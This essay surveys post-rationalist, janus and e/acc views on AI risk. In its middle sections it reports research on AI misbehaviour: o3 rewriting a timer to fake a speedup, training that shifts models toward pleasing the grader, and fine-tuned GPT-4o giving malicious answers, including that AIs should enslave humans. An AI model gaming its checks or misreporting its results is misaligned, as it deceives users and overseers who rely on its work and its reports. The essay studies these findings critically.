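Rao leaves open whether computers could have experiences. He imagines replacing a salamander's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job, and finds no good reason why its experience must either disappear or survive. But he thinks experience requires a world. Children learn to separate themselves from their surroundings because the surroundings exist and have a consistent structure. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned from scraped internet text, which Rao considers a "junk-heap" that is not about the world in the way an infant's visual field is. He concludes that there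 is nothing it is like to be GPT-3. He thinks a superintelligent version of it makes as much sense as Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of blue. Because he sees no mind that could turn hostile, he considers alignment as ordinary a task as setting a thermostat.

Rationalists replied that a system can do harm in pursuit of a goal whether or not it experiences anything. In a LessWrong comment copied onto the essay's page, one commenter asked about future AIs with robot bodies that could invent things and make new plans when old ones failed. The commenter asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build them, that they would never want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to, and rejected all three positions. Rao writes in the essay that we are about as likely to reach an AI that deserves special fear as to discover that ghosts are real, but he gives no calculation.

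The bus schedule example also supports his critics' argument. A schedule can't respond to a road closure, whereas a program might detect it and find another route. Anyone can observe that difference without first deciding whether the program has experiences. The same ability to adapt would make a hostile system hard to stop.

Researchers have since seen trained models pursue the wrong target. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program run faster, and o3 rewrote the timer so that the program would always appear fast (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). This may be a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

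*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how that training changes what a model aims for. The researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions followed the grader's wishes more. The run had included none of the safety training that companies normally add, and favoring a grader is very different from being hostile to humanity. But the result is evidence that training can change whose wishes a model follows, and the experiment did not depend on whether o3 has experiences.

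In a sense this is an engineering problem, as Rao could say. Engineers normally find faults by testing, which works on a bridge because inspection doesn't change how the bridge behaves. But a model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards may do well on exactly the tests that should expose the fault.

Rao's description of AI training is also out of date. He granted that there might be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, because it learned by playing games in a small but orderly world. Companies now train language models partly by letting them run programs, see what happens and try again. By Rao's standard, whether these models have experiences is a more open question than it was for GPT-3.

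In *Prompting is Managing* (2025), Rao responded to an MIT experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT. He compared these writers to managers, who also do less of the work themselves because they are directing it. This is consistent with his 2022 essay, which rejects fear of AI but, unlike effective accelerationism, does not attack safety work to speed up development.

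### janus: the model and its characters

janus belongs to the post-rationalist scene only loosely. Many people in TPOT read janus's Twitter account, but the main essays appeared on LessWrong and addressed people working on alignment. What janus shares with Chapman and Rao is a doubt about the older picture of AI as a single agent pursuing a single goal.

*Simulators* (2022) is about what sort of thing a model like GPT-3 is. In its main training, the model reads text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. The model gets no reward for making anything happen in the world. janus calls the trained model a "simulator" and the characters in its text "simulacra". The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which determine how any situation develops but have no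 goals, although people and animals in the situation may have them.

Suppose a prompt contains an interview between Mira, an astronomer, and Tom, who believes the earth is flat. Mira asks why ships disappear over the horizon hull first, and the text stops just after Tom's name. The model might give a 70 per cent probability to words that begin an excuse about perspective, and 5 per cent to words that begin an admission that he was wrong. The software picks a continuation at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Tom will probably stay stubborn if it picks the excuse, but if it picks the admission, the model's later predictions will be based on a Tom who has changed his mind. When Mira's turn comes, the same model will probably explain the curvature of the earth correctly.

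On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether the model believes the earth is flat, because it can continue both Tom, who believes it, and Mira, who doesn't. janus made the same point about aims, arguing that a good enough predictor could produce characters with any goal and any level of skill. A predictor with no aims of its own can still produce a dangerous character, and that character can act in the world if someone connects the text to a computer's controls.

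The account also suggests an answer to Rao's complaint about internet text. People wrote that text while living in the world, so a model that predicts it well has to capture something about how people and objects behave. This may be enough to make the model capable, even if it has no subjective experience.

*Cyborgism* (2023), which Nicholas Kees wrote with janus, turned the theory into a plan for speeding up alignment research. Kees and janus wanted people to become skilled at steering simulators, rather than hand the research to an autonomous AI whose goals nobody could check. A researcher writes the beginning of a note, asks the model for several continuations, keeps the most promising, edits it and branches again. janus had built a program called Loom that displays the branches as a tree. The model generates many varied ideas, and the human sets the purpose, judges the ideas and keeps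 track of the whole project.

Kees and janus recognised that the same skills could speed up the development of more powerful AI. Their evidence was mostly the experience of a few practised users, which cannot show how much faster the research would go. Since then, AI companies have largely chosen instead to give whole tasks to agents that work alone.

janus was writing about models that had only learned to predict text. Companies now train them further to act as a helpful assistant, and use reinforcement learning to make them better at their tasks, so the theory might no longer apply. Research on model "personas" suggests that part of it does. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, about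 a fifth of the time on a selected set, and some of the answers said that AIs should enslave humans. When the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect did not appear. The code was equally bad in both cases. The likeliest explanation is that the model had learned what sort of character would write it.

Miles Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside the models that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening it made the misbehaviour more or less common. They also produced the same broad misbehaviour by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for wrong answers, so characters evidently still matter after at least some training of that kind.

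Højmark and colleagues' result is harder to fit into janus's theory. A growing preference for whatever the grader wants seems to come from the rewards, and it need not resemble any character in the text the model first learned from. A defender of janus could say that the model has learned to play a character who pleases graders, but if every behaviour counts as a character, the theory predicts nothing. The theory is most useful when its predictions could turn out wrong, such as the prediction that training a model in one bad habit will bring out other traits of people who have that habit. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic defend a view close to janus's in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), and they leave open how well it will hold as companies do more training after the prediction stage.

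## Effective accelerationism and the quarrel with the doomers

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The movement's founders, like Chapman, doubt that anyone can plan the future from first principles. But Chapman wants people to shut down AI systems, while the founders think attempts to control AI's development will do more harm than good. They call their opponents "decels" (short for decelerationists) or "doomers" (people who think advanced AI is likely to kill or disempower humanity).

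### A joke from the small hours

In early 2023, two of the founders of effective accelerationism, who posted as Beff Jezos and bayeslord, discussed its origins with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in a Twitter Space, a live audio room. According to the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, the movement grew out of earlier Spaces in which five to twenty people talked at three or four in the morning about the meaning of life and the future of civilisation. They bonded over making fun of AI safety and effective altruism, and the name was a joke at the altruists' expense. Jezos thought a friend called Zesty, presumably swarthy (@zestular), had come up with it.

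Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces the name to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when three accounts took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". On 31 May, swarthy published a newsletter post defining it, and Jezos and bayeslord posted a list of principles on 10 July. The word "accelerationism" was older. The British philosopher Nick Land had described capitalism as a kind of machine intelligence that was escaping human control. The founders kept the idea that capitalism is intelligent but welcomed it.

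bayeslord also had a political motive. In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if some future invention let small groups destroy civilisation. He argued that preventing this might take intensive surveillance and something close to a world government. bayeslord, who admitted to paraphrasing heavily, took this as a recommendation for a "global panopticon". Bostrom's argument was more conditional than that, but after the pandemic bayeslord found the prospect more realistic. Effective altruists such as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried were also gaining political influence at the time.

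The founders wrote little down. bayeslord said they were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals on LessWrong, so they published short principles and trusted sympathetic readers to understand. This gave critics little to attack, which bayeslord described as a lucky side effect. Jezos made this sound more deliberate when he called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity".

E/acc resembled TPOT in its pseudonyms, private jokes and half-serious manifestos, but there is little evidence that Jezos and bayeslord belonged to the scene. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the announcement, in which Jezos called e/acc a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He seems to have meant the manic, free-associating fringe of technology Twitter, which overlapped with TPOT but was not the same thing. In the 2023 conversation, he and bayeslord talked about physics, audio rooms and talented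 engineers crushed by big-company bureaucracy, but neither mentioned TPOT or post-rationalism. They also had a programme and an enemy, which TPOT as a whole never had.

### The case for speed

The best argument for e/acc is that nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will turn out well, so societies should let many people try many things and keep what works. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the July 2022 list, argues that central control does worse because officials see only part of what is happening, information gets distorted on its way up a hierarchy, and officials' models are too simple for a chaotic system. If the people at the top are corrupt, the damage spreads everywhere. A company, by contrast, can work on a problem it sees close up, and it goes out of business if it is wrong.

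The *Notes* back this up with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 10 per cent a year and the other half shrink by 10 per cent. The industry does not grow in the first year, but the growing firms then make up 55 per cent of it, so it grows by 1 per cent in the second year. If the firms grow and shrink by 30 per cent instead, the industry grows by 9 per cent in the second year. Jezos concludes that regulators who make everyone behave alike slow the process that finds better ways of doing things.

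bayeslord applied similar reasoning to the release of AI models. If a few companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of society has no chance to adapt to them, and anyone who builds a similar model for a criminal purpose has a huge advantage. If models spread as they improve, everyone's defences can improve with them.

Delay also does harm. Andreessen said the main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that when the economy stops growing, politics turns into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Another speaker, anton, pointed out that most people in history lived with hunger and death in childbirth, and that technology, not fretting, had conquered these. If faster research would bring a cure ten years sooner, caution leads to the deaths of the people the cure would have saved in those years, although nobody can name them.

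These are good reasons to be suspicious of broad controls on technology, but trial and error works only if we survive the errors. In the example of the firms, the losers shrink and the rest carry on. If one failure could kill everyone, more variance would make that failure more likely. Fitness also differs from merit. In Fisher's theorem it means success at reproducing, and in a market it means success at selling, so Chapman's recommender systems would count as very fit.

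Jezos used Covid as his example, contrasting China's single national policy with the American states, which tried different policies and, he said, quickly found the best balance between public worry and economic growth. He did not mention that more than a million Americans died. bayeslord makes a stronger argument about releasing models by taking safety seriously, but the argument works only where defenders can keep up with attackers.

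### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos had trained as a theoretical physicist and wanted a deeper foundation than markets. According to the *Notes*, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy. Free energy is energy that can do work, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far that energy has spread out and become useless. Life does this conversion, intelligent life does it better, and capitalism does it on a larger scale. The *Notes* conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow. The *Notes* credit the underlying physics to Jeremy England, who did the work at MIT.

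England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, asked how much heat a living thing must give off to copy itself. A bacterium divides in about twenty minutes. The reverse, in which one of the two cells falls apart into exactly the food and gases that went into it, is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it. England showed that the less likely the reverse of a process is, the more entropy the process must produce. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, gives the version England published in 2013:

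Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

Here Δs is the total entropy that one act of copying adds to the replicator and its surroundings, g is the rate at which each replicator makes copies, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into its ingredients. The formula means that anything that copies itself quickly and lasts a long time must produce at least a certain amount of entropy with each copy.

One of England's examples is an RNA molecule whose population doubles every hour and whose half-life is four years, or about 35,000 hours. The natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5, which gives a minimum of 7 kilocalories of heat per mole. The real reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts so much longer that its minimum would be 16, more than the reaction can supply, so DNA could not copy itself this way at the same speed.

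The inequality gives the minimum entropy that copying must produce, but it doesn't imply that producing more is better. England himself admired the bacterium *E. coli* for its efficiency, because he estimated that it gives off less than three times the minimum.

Kolchinsky argues that the formula does not connect growth and decay in the way people usually think. If it is extended to populations of any size, the minimum dissipation required to make a copy rises without limit as the population grows, which is impossible. The usual interpretation fails because real organisms decay into waste rather than back into their food. Decay is a separate process from copying, and no universal law connects their rates.

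The *Notes* rely more directly on England's later idea of "dissipative adaptation". When an outside source keeps supplying energy to a system, the system tends, other things being equal, towards arrangements that absorb and dissipate a lot of it. A LessWrong post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts England's mathematics but points out that other things are rarely equal, because the outcome also depends on how stable an arrangement is and how easily the system can reach it. Both are close to impossible to calculate for something as complicated as a planet. Mercury dissipates about as much sunlight as the Earth but has no life. A commenter on the post quotes England's 2015 warning that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards". As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no outside source of energy, so the theory does not apply to it.

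Life also produces entropy very inefficiently compared with black holes, so anyone who wanted to maximise entropy would throw matter into them. In the post's thought experiment, a civilisation uses all the energy of the Milky Way and then prevents two black holes, each three times the mass of the sun, from merging. That would cancel more than three trillion years of the civilisation's own entropy production.

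Even if the universe did favour growth, it would not follow that people should help it along. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant says that supporters answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe. But the result could still be bad even if resistance would fail. And if growth is certain anyway, no movement is needed to speed it up.

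The *Notes* declare no particular allegiance to biological life, so what happens to humans in this future is a practical question. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the accelerationists* defended Jezos against the charge that he doesn't care whether AI kills everyone, saying that he values consciousness and expects markets to keep AI in line. That is a fair account of his motives, but in the *Notes* he reassures readers by claiming that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, and he gives no evidence for this. A future with conscious machines and no people would also satisfy the principles in the *Notes*.

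### Despair and its cures

Jezos also had a personal reason to value the physics. He said that thinking about the eventual heat death of the universe could make a physicist a nihilist, and that seeing life as part of a larger process had pulled him out of it. He wanted to do the same for talented friends who had become depressed about the future, in his view because they had read too much LessWrong and Yudkowsky, and he had heard of suicides.

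Michael Valentine Smith, the former CFAR instructor from the Berkeley reading circle, had noticed the same despair and proposed a different cure. In late November 2022, he published the essay "Here's the exit" on LessWrong under the name Valentine. He wrote that his years absorbed in the AI story had felt thrilling and "epic" but ended in severe depression and a brush with suicide. He thought many readers were caught in a similar "game", driven by their bodies' alarm systems.

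Valentine argued that a racing heart helps someone who has to act within minutes, but AI is not that kind of threat to a person sitting at a screen. Someone whose heart races at the thought of it is therefore not responding to their actual surroundings. He thought the fear came from an older pain, and that endless strategising about AI kept people from feeling that pain, as drink does for an alcoholic. He advised people to notice when the thoughts came up, pause, feel their feet and their breath, and let themselves be afraid for a few seconds at a time. He did not deny that the risk was real, but he thought people could help with it only once they were "sober", and that until then they would make it worse.

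Some readers recognised themselves, including one who still thought AI might kill everyone. Others said their experience was nothing like this and they simply did not want the people they loved to die. The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions but objected to the all-or-nothing framing, since people can do good work while still learning to handle their emotions. Another reader imagined someone locked in a room with a five-digit combination lock and only a few days to live without water. That person's situation is urgent even though no single minute decides whether they survive. Someone replied that panic would still make it harder to work through the combinations, which is true and probably the most useful part of Valentine's advice.

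Jezos and Valentine both tried to help people who were suffering, Jezos by telling them to build things and Valentine by telling them to look inward first. Neither answered whether AI is dangerous, though Valentine at least said so and deliberately set the arguments about AI aside. Jezos treated people's despair as a reason to reject the belief that AI is dangerous, but a belief can be true even if it makes people miserable.

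### From the pause letter to the debate

The quarrel became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter. It called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. More than a thousand people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that the letter did not go far enough and that large training runs should stop everywhere. e/acc's supporters were dispirited to see technologists campaign against their own technology before it had done any demonstrable harm. By then the movement had spread well beyond its founders. It attracted well-known people including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and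 some of them added "e/acc" to their Twitter names.

That same month the musician Grimes warned the founders in a Twitter Space that they were "freaking people out" and causing non-profits to panic and press for regulation. If she was right, the movement's style was working against its main aim.

The founders have also insisted that they are not against safety research. bayeslord, tired of hearing that e/acc opposed alignment work, said the founders thought "reliability engineering is valuable work" but wanted the "apocalyptoids" and the power-hungry to lose. This is consistent with Jezos's demand that companies stop "neutering" their models, as long as reliability means that a model does what its user wants. The founders' position does not address the fear behind most alignment research that a model may do what people want in tests and something else later.

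Critics on the left objected to both camps. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers" and complained of their "god complex". Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, called effective altruism and e/acc a thin philosophical veneer over Silicon Valley's old impulses. She argues that both movements assume extremely powerful AI is close, and that this draws attention away from underpaid labour, biased software and the rights of artists. The assumption looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did when she wrote, but the prospect of more powerful AI does not remove the harms she listed. A Techdirt article of May 2025, *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, accused e/acc, which began as a protest against people who wanted to run everyone else's lives, of putting an "inevitable" technology above human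 dignity.

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, and the next day he posted a photograph under his real name. His pseudonymous account had more than 67,000 followers by then, and Studio Dirt described him as the most recognisable figure in a movement that called itself leaderless.

Two months later, in February 2024, Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who had co-founded the open-source AI group EleutherAI and then the safety company Conjecture. In the recording, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, they first discuss whether any technology should be banned, then move on to leaded petrol, the publication of F-16 fighter designs, and a method for triggering "false vacuum collapse", a hypothetical event in physics that would destroy everything it reached.

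These examples make Leahy's best point. Leaded petrol sold well for decades while it poisoned people who had never chosen to buy it, and governments had to ban it. Vacuum collapse is the extreme case, because one person's experiment would kill everyone. Anyone who would restrict that experiment accepts that some technology needs controls, and the argument moves on to which technology, and who should decide. Verdon's best point is about who should decide. Leahy's examples do not remove the danger of an authority strong enough to stop everyone in the world from building something, which may be captured or simply be wrong.

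Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who thinks AI could well kill everyone, took detailed notes for *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*. He found that he and the two debaters saw the world in surprisingly similar ways, with a few very important differences. He divided Jezos into three characters. The reasonable one was willing to discuss how much regulation was too much, admitted at least once that he valued things other than growth, and asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which have no good answers. The bold one kept switching between modest claims and much larger ones. The third was a troll who appeared only on Twitter.

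During the debate, Leahy said that society must limit competition and that the state ultimately enforces such limits by force. Verdon responded mildly at the time, but he soon went back to trolling and accused Leahy on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz called the accusation nonsense. He thought Leahy had chosen his words badly but had only described how all law works. Mowshowitz is hardly neutral, but he had given Verdon a good deal of credit first. Some LessWrong readers were also unhappy with their own side. One thought Leahy's combative public manner made AI safety look bad, and another feared that the feud would damage the rationalists' own judgement.

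Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a campaign group, according to the Modern CTO Podcast. E/acc still has no organisation that could speak for it. Verdon founded Extropic, which designs AI chips that compute with random thermal noise. In 2023, still under the name Jezos, he told Andreessen that he wanted to run AI on entirely new kinds of hardware so that nobody could stop its development by cutting off the supply of chips.
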